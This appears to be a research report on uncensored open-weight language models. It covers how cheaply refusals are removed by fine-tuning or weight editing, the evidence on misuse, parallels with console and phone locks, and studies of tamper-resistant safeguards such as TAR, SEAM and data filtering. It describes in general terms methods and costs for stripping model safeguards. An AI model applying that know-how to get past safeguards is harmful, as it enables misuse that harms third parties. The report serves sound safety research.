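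The UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, a few days before Moonshot published the weights. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached 28.5. The safeguards on Moonshot's hosted version did not stop the model from trying to develop exploits, so it seems to have been limited more by its skill than by its refusals. A copy with its refusals removed would probably have got about as far.

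Most uncensored models are far below this level. The most common size in Sokhansanj's data is about 8 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of Kimi K3's size. GLM-5.3 also needs data-centre hardware. The 80% compliance rate applies to models that people can run at home, but they would have to rent a server to run the models behind the exploit results. Together, these findings don't show that a model running on a laptop could match those results.

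Good answers may also fail to help someone who has to do physical work. In a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory, help from AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of biology tasks (Hong and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, February 2026). This is better evidence about practical help than any compliance rate. But the models dated from mid-2025, and a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. It also measured the effect of having any AI help, so it cannot show what removing refusals would add.

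### What counts as malicious use?

10a Labs classed 25% of the applications built on uncensored models as malicious, while Lin and colleagues put the figure at 6%. In the Lin study, two security professionals spent a week reading the code and instructions of programs on GitHub and confirmed that 229 used uncensored models. They judged 14 of these to be malicious and described most of the rest as having harmless purposes.

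The two figures measure different things. 10a Labs looked for tools for crimes such as hacking and fraud. All 14 programs in Lin and colleagues' smaller study were for erotic role-play or storytelling, which they count as cybercrime along with hacking. Their reviewers found no hacking programs on GitHub, although ten of the websites in their study offered help with hacking or malicious code. 10a Labs searched later and found seven times as many programs, but relied on GPT-5 to sort them. Neither percentage shows what share of users do harm, because one popular program can have more users than a hundred obscure ones.

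There is direct evidence that criminals are interested in uncensored models, though little of it is public. Lin and colleagues collected 16,106 listings from three underground forums and found 32 about uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, including the criminal chatbot WormGPT. In the other twelve, experienced users explained how to build a private alternative instead of paying for one. A criminal who runs a model at home has no reason to post about it, so the listings can only give a minimum estimate of criminal interest.

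The most serious case in the study is Muah.AI, the erotic role-play service that ran on two Dolphin models. Users had uploaded scenarios involving the sexual abuse of children. The company banned such scenarios and began to delete them, but some users looked for ways around the ban.

Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks, linked to more than 70 deaths, in which AI served as an operational assistant. The count covers AI tools of any kind, at least 11 in all, so it is evidence that attackers use AI, but not that they need uncensored models.

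What publishers advertise gives some idea of the demand. Lin and colleagues sorted their 11,598 uncensored models by the tags and descriptions that came with them:

| Advertised purpose | Models |
|---|---|
| General uncensored answers | 5,056 |
| Erotic role-play | 3,446 |
| Erotic storytelling | 2,369 |
| Unrestricted programming | 807 |
| Offensive security | 413 |
| Medical advice and anatomy | 390 |

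A model can appear in more than one row. Erotic role-play outnumbers offensive security by about eight to one. The study lists all of these as malicious functions, but sexual fiction about adults is legal in many countries, and questions about anatomy are usually innocent. People who work in programming, medicine and security are more likely to run into refusals because their fields involve sensitive knowledge.

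Security testers have a particularly good reason to want a model that complies, because they often have to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is dangerous. Anthropic gave access to Mythos Preview for this kind of work to selected defenders, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. A tester outside such a programme may have to use an open model. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders as well as attackers.

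Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) gives further examples. Schwartz, the head of an AI security company, mentions catching criminals and doing security research. Hunter, a scientist at the counterterrorism research centre NCITE, says police may use a modified model to simulate possible terrorist attacks.

### Is an uncensored model just a search engine?

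Weidmann, Heretic's creator, told Michigan Public that AI is an information processing and retrieval system, like a search engine. On this view, a refusal withholds information that a library or web search would provide, and mostly inconveniences people with ordinary reasons for asking. Arditi, whose research tools like Heretic build on, is less sure of this view.

Tech Against Terrorism tried to test the claim that the information is available anyway. It ran automated web searches for its prompts to gather what a competent person could find in a similar time, then graded how much the model's answer added. About a third of all responses gave real help beyond the search results. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons that went further than public sources, and nine gave accurate, usable instructions.

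If those grades are right, the models offered more help than a search engine does. But only two of the 27 were uncensored, so at least 13 of the 15 still had whatever refusals their developers had given them. The pilot is therefore stronger evidence that AI can help attackers than that this help comes from removing refusals. The grades are also judgements of written answers, and the trial by Hong and colleagues is a reason not to assume that better instructions lead to success in a laboratory.

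Hunter worries more about encouragement than information. Some abliterated models respond enthusiastically to a plan for a bomb, and Hunter fears the effect on someone who has nobody else to talk to. This concern would remain even if every fact in the answer were public, because a search engine doesn't praise people for asking. No study described here measures how often models respond this way or whether it changes what people do.

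Weidmann's comparison is weakest for models that can act. One of Anthropic's researchers had GLM-5.3 look for flaws in a copy of a popular browser for a day and gave it less than an hour of attention. The model found several unreported flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. That session would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. A search engine could have found a description of the Chrome flaw, but it could not have written the attack or found the unreported flaws.

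## Which technical locks on consoles and phones held, and why?

Removing a model's refusals is easy partly because the user has the whole file and can load it with any program. Console and phone makers have an advantage over model developers because they also design the chip that runs the software. Microsoft used that advantage to keep almost every Xbox One owner from bypassing the console's locks for more than twelve years, while Nintendo lost control of the first Switch in about one year.

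### How a device lock works

A locked device checks its software every time it starts. Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices* describes the steps. The first program, the boot ROM, is built into the chip at the factory, and nobody can change it afterwards. It contains a public key, which can check Apple's signatures but cannot make new ones. The boot ROM checks that Apple signed the next program, a loader called iBoot, before running it. iBoot does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. If a check fails, the owner has to connect the phone to a computer and restore it to factory settings. Someone who alters the kernel can't sign the new version, because only Apple has the private key.

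The Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot* describes a similar chain. For each piece of software, an Android phone calculates a hash, a number that changes if any part of the software changes, and compares it with a value the manufacturer signed. The main system is too large to check all at once, so the phone checks each part as it reads it.

A signature shows who approved a program, but the program can still have bugs. The 2013 iPhone jailbreak evasi0n exploited bugs in software that Apple had signed. The maker can fix such bugs with an update, but the old version still has a valid signature, so an owner could reinstall it to bring the bugs back. PlayStation 3 modders reinstalled old system software using a copy of Sony's repair tool.

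To prevent downgrades, many devices record the newest software version they have run and refuse anything older. Some keep the record in fuses, tiny parts of the chip that the device can blow but never restore. JonLuca's *How the Nintendo Switch prevents downgrades by irreparably blowing its own fuses* traces the idea to the Xbox 360 in 2007. Suppose version 4 of a console's software blows a fourth fuse. Version 3 starts only if no more than three fuses are blown, so it will no longer run on that console.

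Fuses can also harm owners who only want a different system. In January 2026, new firmware for some OnePlus phones introduced this protection, and several enthusiasts' phones stopped working after they tried to install an older version or custom firmware. According to Android Authority's *Here's why OnePlus bricked your phone when you tried downgrading it* (2026), OnePlus said it had paused downgrades for security reasons and would allow them again in its next regular update. The article adds that a blown fuse can be undone only by replacing the motherboard.

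### The Switch flaw that no update could fix

All of these checks depend on the boot ROM. In April 2018, Kate Temkin of the hacking group ReSwitched and the group fail0verflow each released an exploit for a flaw in the boot ROM of the Nintendo Switch's Nvidia chip. The exploits had little practical use at first, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Unpatchable hardware exploit leaves Nintendo facing security nightmare*, because hobbyists still had to build tools that ran on the console's own system. But Nintendo could not fix the flaw in Switches it had already sold.

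Nintendo could fix the flaw in new Switches. By July 2018 some units in shops no longer had it, according to a hacker quoted in Engadget's *Nintendo reportedly closes 'unpatchable' flaw in new Switch units* (2018). These units came with older system software that had a different flaw, so they could still be modified until their owners updated them. PC Perspective's *Thou shalt not have unapproved fun on thy Nintendo Switch* (2018) advised anyone who wanted to modify a Switch to look for a used one.

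Nintendo still controlled the online services for the older consoles. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) mentions detecting modified consoles and locking them out of online play as one of the company's remaining options. Nintendo did ban consoles, and its *Error Codes* describes the bans as permanent. A ban leaves the modification in place, but someone who plays online with friends loses much more from it than someone who plays copied games alone.

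Nintendo went further with the Switch 2, launched in June 2025. A month earlier, *Pirating games on your Nintendo Switch?* (Morris, 2025) reported that a new user agreement let the company disable a console remotely. The bans that followed were milder and affected people who had used the MIG, a cartridge that loads copies of Switch games from a memory card. A banned console stayed banned after a factory reset but could still play games offline, according to BGR's *Nintendo Just Banned A Ton Of Switch 2 Consoles*.

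Tom's Hardware's *After just 12 days Nintendo is already nuking Switch 2 consoles* reports that some of those owners said they had copied only games they owned. In September 2026 another wave of bans hit people who denied any piracy. One had bought a console and games from a large Japanese retailer two days before. According to Notebookcheck, a Chinese player counted at least 150 people reporting bans on one social network, but the site cautions that social media is a poor guide to the total. Nobody has confirmed the cause. One theory, according to Gear Live (2026), is that the bans were triggered by subscription codes that resellers had obtained by fraud. If that is right, Nintendo punished some buyers for what a seller did. The ban applies to the console, so signing in with another account doesn't help, and the ban would presumably remain if the console were resold.

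### Why did the Xbox One last twelve years?

Microsoft released the Xbox One in November 2013, and no one publicly broke its start-up protection until early 2026. Tony Chen, who worked on the console's security with the chip maker AMD, gave Microsoft's explanation in a 2019 talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*. According to the talk's summary, the designers assumed that the attacker would own the console and could open it, so they built a custom chip that trusts nothing it reads from outside, including data from the hard drive and the console's working memory.

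The summary also wrongly says that no one had cracked Sony's PlayStation 4 in its first six years. Hackers ran copied games on older PS4 software in 2018.

RE//verse's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the summary of a conference talk on breaking the console, agrees that the design was unusually strong. Microsoft protected each layer of software separately and changed the keys between versions, so breaking one version doesn't let anyone decrypt or run the next. On Sony's PS3, by contrast, one published key worked on every console Sony had sold. The Xbox One's boot ROM was the only critical code Microsoft couldn't replace, and the designers kept it tiny and filled it with countermeasures such as random delays.

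Markus Gaasedelen broke the Xbox One's boot ROM by disturbing the chip's voltage so that it made errors. TechSpot calls this the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences. Microsoft can't patch it, but the attack works only on the original 2013 model and is too complex for widespread use, according to TweakTown's *12 years after release, the Xbox One has finally been hacked*. The lock therefore still holds for nearly everyone who owns an Xbox One. George Hotz's 2010 attack on the PS3's hypervisor had a similar limit.

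Many people who follow console security also credit Developer Mode with helping the Xbox One's locks hold. Anyone can register as a developer and switch an ordinary Xbox One into this mode, which runs their own programs in a compartment separate from commercial games. A Microsoft developer reportedly described this as a deliberate way to separate hobbyists from pirates. A partial break followed in 2024. One of its makers, quoted in De Meo's *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online*, said it was not a jailbreak, because it gave control only of the compartment that Developer Mode already opens. The break didn't allow piracy, but it shows that Developer Mode had not removed all interest in breaking the console.

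Developer Mode can only partly explain why the console's locks held. Microsoft didn't open it to the public until 2016, and the locks had already held for more than two years by then.

*The 'Unhackable' Xbox One Finally Got Hacked* (2026), a blog post, praises the hardware but argues that Microsoft's best defence was that nobody cared enough about the console to spend months attacking it. The Xbox One sold far fewer units than the PS4, and many of its games also came out on PCs, where they were easier to pirate.

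All three explanations probably contain some truth, but the way the Xbox One was finally hacked favours the hardware explanation. If the console had lasted only because nobody bothered to look, the first determined researcher should have found an ordinary software bug, but Gaasedelen had to interfere with the chip's power supply. The case for Developer Mode has the same weakness as the argument about Linux on the PS3. Both consoles combined an outlet for hobbyists with strong security, so it is hard to tell how much the outlet helped.

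### What ended the rush to jailbreak iPhones?

Jailbreaking declined after its peak in early 2013. New jailbreaks came out less often and covered fewer phones, and in December 2018 Jay Freeman stopped taking payments for new purchases in Cydia, the unofficial app store. The decline is hard to measure because Freeman's counts from 2013 have no good equivalent for later years.

Apple's locks became stronger during this time. Its servers have to approve each installation of iOS, and they stop approving old versions soon after a new one appears, so an owner who updates usually can't return to a version with a known security hole. Apple also added protections inside iOS, so a jailbreak had to exploit more bugs at once.

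Those bugs became valuable. In 2015 the company Zerodium, which bought unpublished flaws and sold them to governments, offered $1 million for a way to take over an iPhone through its browser. By 2019 its top offer was $2 million. The developers of evasi0n had given their bugs away. But the highest prices were for remote attacks that require nothing from the victim, whereas a jailbreak can rely on the owner's help. Prices also rose partly because the locks had improved, so the value of bugs is not a fully separate explanation for why the locks held.

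Meanwhile, Apple added features that people had been jailbreaking their phones to get, which left them fewer reasons to take the risk. iOS 7 brought a panel of quick settings in September 2013, and iOS 8 allowed keyboards from other companies a year later.

In 2019 a researcher published checkm8, a flaw in the boot ROM of every iPhone from the 4S to the X. Apple could not fix it on phones it had sold, just as Nintendo could not fix the Switch, and a jailbreak based on it soon followed. But there was no rush to jailbreak like the one in February 2013. If stronger locks had been the main thing holding people back, the flaw should have brought many of them back to jailbreaking. The comparison is imperfect, because the jailbreak needed a computer at every restart and didn't work on the newest phones. Still, it suggests that by 2019 many owners no longer wanted what jailbreaking offered.

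### Remote attestation makes the server the lock

Many Android phones let their owners install a different operating system. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* describes a warning screen that a phone shows at start-up if its system was signed with the owner's key instead of the manufacturer's. The phone then starts normally.

Some apps are stricter than the phone. They use remote attestation, a check by which a server makes a device prove that its software is unmodified. Google offered this service to app makers as SafetyNet and later replaced it with Play Integrity. It works roughly like this:

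1. The app asks Google's software on the phone for a report on the device.
2. Google evaluates the report and returns a signed verdict.
3. The app sends the verdict to its own company's server, which decides whether to accept the phone.

In the strictest version, a key locked inside the phone's hardware signs a record of how the phone started. The operating system can't read this key, so a modified system can't simply forge a record of an unmodified start.

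A phone that fails the check can still make calls, browse the web and run most apps. But a banking app may not open, and the game Pokémon Go began blocking modified phones in 2016. Modders have kept finding ways to make an altered phone pass, and Google has kept blocking those methods. Moving the proof into hardware has made this harder for modders but hasn't stopped them.

The check also fails some secure phones. GrapheneOS, a version of Android designed for security, verifies its own software at every start, but it has long failed Google's stricter checks because Google certifies only systems from manufacturers it has agreements with. A bank that relies on the result is therefore partly testing whether the phone's software comes from one of those manufacturers. GrapheneOS users can lose access to a payment app even though their phones may be harder to attack than the ones that pass.

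### AI tools on both sides in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, modders broke two current consoles within weeks of each other. *A New PS5 Jailbreak Is Here* (Harper, 2026) reported on September 29 that a PlayStation 5 jailbreak worked on many versions of the system software. *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) reported that by mid-October players were using it to run PlayStation 2 discs and pirate games. Barr thinks the work sped up after Sony announced that it would stop making discs for new games by 2028. As with the removal of Linux from the PS3, taking a feature away from owners may have given skilled people a reason to attack the console.

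A Switch 2 jailbreak followed on October 22. Sammy Hajhamid had OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, look for a way in, which took about two weeks. TechSpot's *Nintendo Switch 2 jailbreaking is here, with homebrew, modding, and reverse engineering* (2026) describes a small robotic switch that pressed the power button whenever Codex crashed the console. The jailbreak required a computer and a particular programming game, and it had to be repeated after every restart.

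The game disappeared from Nintendo's online shop in the US and Europe almost at once. On November 10, nineteen days after the release, an update closed the hole in the operating system, according to *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026). Owners who stay on the old version keep the jailbreak, but they will have trouble with games that require a newer version. An update could not fix the first Switch, because its flaw was in the boot ROM.

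Sony also closed the hole behind the PS5 jailbreak. A developer then demonstrated what appeared to be a new exploit on the repaired version but kept it private, and Sony released another update. AI tools also helped Sony, because modders lose a flaw when it is reported to the manufacturer early. *The Famed PS5 Linux Project Lead Quits* (Rudra, 2026) reports that Andy Nguyen, who led the project to run Linux on the PS5, quit in September after people using AI to search for bugs reported an exploit to Sony against Nguyen's wishes.

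AI has made security holes quicker to find, for attackers and defenders alike. Console makers can tolerate this as long as they can release a fix within weeks and give owners a reason to install it. Barr also points out that most players don't have the time or patience to jailbreak anything, which matches the small shares of Wii and iPhone owners who did.

### Which of these does a downloaded model have?

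The measures rely on four different things, and a model on a user's own disk has little of any of them:

| What the measure relies on | Example on a device | On a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| A secret key, and a chip that demands its signature | Xbox One start-up | Missing; runtimes load altered files |
| Updates, and a block on older versions | Switch 2 update, fuses | Missing; old copies keep working |
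| A server that the user needs | Nintendo's bans, Play Integrity | Missing; the model works offline |
| Reduced demand | Developer Mode, Apple's new features | Available, with limits |

A developer can sign a model file, which would help users avoid fakes such as the infected copies on Hugging Face, but the signature protects only people who want the original. A console's chip blocks unsigned software, whereas someone who wants an altered model can use a program that doesn't check signatures. A phone maker could perhaps keep apps that load altered models out of its store, but an ordinary PC runs whatever its owner installs.

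Servers matter more for the largest models, because most people who want to run a model as large as GLM-5.3 have to rent the hardware. The company that rents it out can refuse a customer, which gives that company some control but doesn't give the developer any. Most people download small models, and no company is involved after the download.

A developer could still try to reduce demand for uncensored models. Many people seek them out for fiction, security work or medical questions, and the developer could train the original model to refuse fewer of these harmless requests. Apple's experience suggests that this would draw some of those people back. It would have little effect on people who want help with a crime, just as Developer Mode offered nothing to pirates.

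Lower demand also protects a model less than it protects a console. Breaking the Xbox One took rare skill and a lot of patience, so it mattered how many people wanted to try. Removing a model's refusals takes little effort and is often automated. Even if nine out of ten people lost interest in uncensored models, one of the others could still publish an uncensored copy for everyone else.

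## Can a safeguard built into open weights survive modification?

The developer of an open-weight model controls only the contents of the file, not the user's computer, so it can't block altered versions the way a console maker can with a chip that rejects altered software. Developers can still try to train a model so that its safeguards are hard to remove, or so that an attacker gains little by removing them. No method has yet withstood every attack researchers have tried on it. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the training data has held up much longer than defences added afterwards, but it works only for some kinds of harm.

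### Why refusals come off so easily

Training a model to refuse changes whether it answers but doesn't remove what it learned in pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier finding that fine-tuning typically adds only a thin "wrapper" around a model's existing abilities. A little more training can bring those abilities back.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) point out in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* that attackers who fine-tune a model are often just removing its refusals, because it already has the harmful knowledge. They don't have to teach it any chemistry or hacking. This is also why uncensored copies keep most of the original's abilities.

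Refusals can also weaken by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports that models fine-tuned on harmless data became more willing to answer harmful requests and lost little ability. A company that trains an open model on its customer-service records could weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

Some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself after pretraining, with methods called unlearning, but these mostly seem to hide it. In an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples undid the unlearning.

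### What does it cost to undo a safeguard?

Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo a safeguard built into a model's weights. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), an attacker can undo any such safeguard with enough training on enough data. The important measure is therefore how much data, computing and skill the attacker needs.

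*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compares this to the ratings for safes. A TL-15 rating certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. It does not cover an hour-long attack or one with different tools.

A tamper-resistant model also has to remain useful. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) notes that a developer could get strong tamper resistance by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would no longer work.

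Researchers usually measure tamper resistance in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the software runs a batch of examples through the model and adjusts the weights once. The number of steps says little about the price, though. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attacks ran for about 10,000 steps and took some 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs. If renting each GPU costs $3 an hour, that comes to about $100:

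2 GPUs × 17 hours × $3 = $102

O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that someone able to run 100 steps almost certainly has the equipment and skill to run thousands more. Good data may be a bigger obstacle. For their attacks, they used an existing collection of biology texts, whose makers had spent over $200,000 on it and the accompanying tests.

Removing safeguards takes less and less skill. The forum post *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* argues that once an AI model can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is mostly a matter of how much the attacker has to spend. Heretic had already automated most of the work of removing ordinary refusals by late 2025.

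### Training against simulated attacks

In 2024 the most prominent defence was Tamirisa and colleagues' Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). During training, TAR repeatedly simulates an attacker's fine-tuning, measures how harmful the model would become, and adjusts the real model so that the same attack would be less effective. Training also aims to keep the model's behaviour on ordinary text close to the original. The developers reported that TAR could withstand hundreds of steps of fine-tuning, and up to 5,000 in some tests.

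Another defence from 2024, Representation Noising (RepNoise), trains a model so that harmful questions produce activations resembling random noise. Its developers reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

Qi and colleagues repeated these tests with small changes, and both defences often failed. The original RepNoise test had presented the training examples in the same order every time. When the team shuffled them and ran the same attack five times, the defence failed in some runs. Results also changed when the team used a different version of the training software, changed the settings slightly or reworded the text around the test questions. An attacker whose first attempt fails can try again, so a defence has to withstand the best of many attempts.

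The TAR and RepNoise developers claimed protection only against fine-tuning, within limits they described. Qi and colleagues credit them with early progress and accept that such methods may still make attacks harder in some cases.

TamperBench, by Hossain and colleagues, tested a wider range of models against nine kinds of tampering. It covered 21 open models, five of them with added defences, and tried 40 variations of each attack on each model. Answers to harmful requests were scored from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more specific and convincing answers. The benchmark excluded altered models that had lost more than 10% of their score on a test of knowledge and reasoning, because a badly damaged model may comply without being useful. All 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack.

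TAR reduced the worst score for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.88 to 0.76. But even before any attack, the defended model got only about 18% of the knowledge test questions right, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Few people would use a model that had lost so much accuracy, however safe it was. Of the 27 points lost, 8 came from not following the required answer format and the rest from wrong answers.

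Hossain and colleagues also built seven defences into each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack, which used at most 64 training steps and data containing only 2% harmful examples. After the team tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, it reduced the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Such a defence could be useful to the company with the customer-service records, where a few harmful examples might slip in, but it would not stop someone trying to remove the refusals.

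### Can training spread refusal through the model?

TAR and RepNoise are designed to protect a model against an attacker who trains it further. But an attacker can also remove refusals without any training, by editing the weights, because refusal depends on a small part of the model's internal state. Kuo and colleagues tried this kind of attack on TAR and on SEAM, a 2025 defence. SEAM links a model's harmful and ordinary abilities so that training it for harm makes it worse at everything else, but editing the weights without training doesn't trigger this effect.

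The table shows how many harmful prompts an 8-billion-parameter Llama model answered:

| Added defence | Before editing | Any of 96 edited versions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 85% |
| SEAM | 2% | 73% |
| TAR | 5% | 26% |

The last column counts a prompt as answered if at least one of 96 edited versions answered it. That exaggerates the danger from a published uncensored model, which is a single version. When the team chose one version in advance, the SEAM model answered 58% of the prompts, but the TAR model answered only 6%. On a second set of prompts, the figures were 84% and 30%. TAR therefore offers real resistance to this kind of editing but remains weak against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues also found that both defences generally made the model worse at following ordinary instructions.

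A more direct response is to make refusal depend on more of the model. During training, the developer disables the part that refusal normally relies on and teaches the model to refuse anyway. If this works, the model can still refuse after an attacker removes that part.

One of the five defended models in TamperBench used ReFAT, a defence of this type. ReFAT may help against the attack it was designed for, but fine-tuning still made the model comply. In 2026 Kuo and colleagues proposed a similar method that developers can add to TAR or SEAM, and it lowered the success rate of attacks that don't involve training by 10% to 20%. Even if the reduction were 20 percentage points, the SEAM model in the table would still answer more than half of the harmful prompts.

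Spreading refusal more widely still leaves the harmful knowledge in the model, so an attacker can look for another way to reach it. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three small open models, including one with a self-destructing safeguard like SEAM and another that its developers had trained for safety from pretraining onwards. Attacks that took little compute and no training led to many more harmful answers. The paper recommends that developers test a model against changes to its prompts, activations and weights before releasing it.

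### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learns something, removing its refusals cannot reveal it. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They filtered out text on biological topics that could be relevant to weapons for all but one of the models, which learned from the unfiltered data.

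The filter flagged any text that contained at least two key terms from a list drawn from 24,453 scientific documents. The strict version removed every flagged document, about 8% of the pretraining data, including many harmless ones. In a milder version, a small classifier screened the flagged documents for the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as the training.

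The team then asked the models multiple-choice questions about facts that are related to biological weapons but not dangerous in themselves. Some were too easy to guess, since always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46%, so the team dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. It also ran a harder version in which the models couldn't compare the choices, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

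Next, the team tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of biology text. Existing defences added after pretraining had withstood less than a tenth as much. Further training on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a defence that disrupts how a model processes harmful text.

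Filtering fails when the user supplies the missing information. The team wrote 1,000 questions, each easy for a non-expert to answer after reading the summary of a particular biology paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. Adding circuit breaking made them worse at using it, but no combination of defences worked when the team both trained a model further and gave it the summary.

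O'Brien and colleagues argue that a model adds little in this situation, because someone who can search for the right paper can also read it. Their argument is convincing when a single summary answers the question, but less so when an AI agent can find and combine dozens of papers. An agent without background knowledge might also search badly, as people outside a field often do. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

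The experiment has other limits. The models were weaker than other open models of their size and had no training as chatbots. The tests measured knowledge of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. The team also tried adding documents with deliberate errors about biology to the training data, but found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and the filtered models sometimes scored higher afterwards.

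Filtering training data probably can't replace refusals in every case. In studies that removed toxic text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to trick into misbehaving. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in relatively few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with anything. Filtering is also difficult to apply to hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

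How a developer filters the data also matters. OpenAI filtered the pretraining data for gpt-oss and also roughly halved its use of several biology datasets. o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability, had learned from the full datasets. Yet after OpenAI removed refusals from both models, they did about equally well on biology tests. OpenAI's reduction apparently had little effect, even though the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* clearly removed knowledge. Developers rarely publish enough detail about their filters to explain the difference.

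### Attacking one's own model before release

Even if a developer can't prevent tampering, it can find out before release what a tampered model could do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the larger version of gpt-oss for harm before releasing it in August 2025. OpenAI assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, access to specialised data and at least a million dollars for computing, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

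The team first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate dropped to nearly zero, and it did not lose ability on general tests. The team then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in hacking, with 264 challenges from security competitions.

One of OpenAI's two questions was whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the company's "High" level of capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compared the altered model with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that was itself below High. The altered model scored lower than o3 on all but one of the company's own biology tests, and led by one point on that one. In the hacking tests, neither model could break into any of five simulated networks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks, so removing its refusals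 made no difference there. OpenAI's internal safety group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either area.

The company also asked whether the release would add much to what open models could already do in biology. On most tests, a model from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba scored about as well as the unaltered gpt-oss. In additional tests with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, the altered version scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek's model with web browsing.

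Wallace and colleagues gave the harmful training only to their own model, gpt-oss. They therefore probably underestimated what attackers could do with competing open models, which makes gpt-oss look like a bigger advance than it was. They also used fairly small datasets and simple tools, and did not train gpt-oss on the documents that the filter had removed. These shortcuts may have made the model look safer than it is, since a determined attacker might do better on all three.

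The results support only a narrow claim, that in August 2025 a well-funded attacker using similar methods would have gained little from gpt-oss beyond what other models already offered. They don't show that gpt-oss will stay safe, because someone may later find a better way to train the same weights, which the developer can no longer withdraw. They also provide little evidence about newer models such as GLM-5.3, which found and exploited unreported browser flaws a year after these results.

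Comparing a new model only with existing ones can also miss large gains that build up over many releases, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose each new open model scores 3 points higher than the best one before it. Each developer could truthfully say that its release added little, yet after ten releases the best open model would score 30 points higher. Developers therefore also need a fixed limit, such as OpenAI's High level. Testing against that limit reduces risk only if developers are willing to keep models that fail private.

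### What is known about larger models?

Researchers have tested most of these defences only on models with 8 billion parameters or fewer. There is better evidence that larger models without added defences are as easy to alter as smaller ones. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned models with 32 and 70 billion parameters on just 64 harmful examples. The models reached harm scores of 0.86 and 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for smaller models from the same families under a similar attack.

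GLM-5.3 is much closer to the frontier, and Anthropic's researchers removed most of its refusals for about $4,400, which is very little compared with the cost of developing such a model. But that figure covers only the removal of ordinary refusals. Nobody appears to have published a test of TAR, SEAM or a refusal-spreading defence on a model of that size.

Developers report little about tampering. Casper and colleagues checked the technical reports for ten widely downloaded model families released in 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, often in only a few sentences. None mentioned training the model to resist tampering, and only OpenAI reported tests of a model it had deliberately altered for harmful use. Some developers may have done such work without publishing it, but this kind of testing was still uncommon in mid-2026.

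Casper and colleagues also found that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands of steps or examples, but independent tests had confirmed resistance to several hundred steps at best. They consider it unclear whether developers can build in enough resistance to create a real barrier to misuse.

### Is it worth raising the cost?

The case for tamper resistance is that most people won't try very hard to remove a safeguard. Few iPhone owners would have jailbroken their phones if each had needed to find a new security flaw. If removing a model's refusals took weeks of expert work, almost nobody would do it on impulse, and some people with bad intentions would give up or make mistakes. A defence could also damage the altered model, making it less useful for harm.

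Most users of uncensored models download a copy that someone else has altered. If a team spends $4,400 altering a model and 10,000 people download the result, the work costs 44 cents per download, and the people who download it pay none of that. A defence that made the work ten times as expensive would raise the figure to only $4.40. To keep uncensored copies away from casual users, a defence therefore has to stop nearly everyone who can remove the refusals and is willing to share the result.

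Delaying modification could still be useful. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 appeared within days of its release. If a defence had held for three months, software companies could have used the model to find and fix flaws in their products before attackers had an uncensored copy. No defence tested so far gives a developer good reason to expect a three-month delay.

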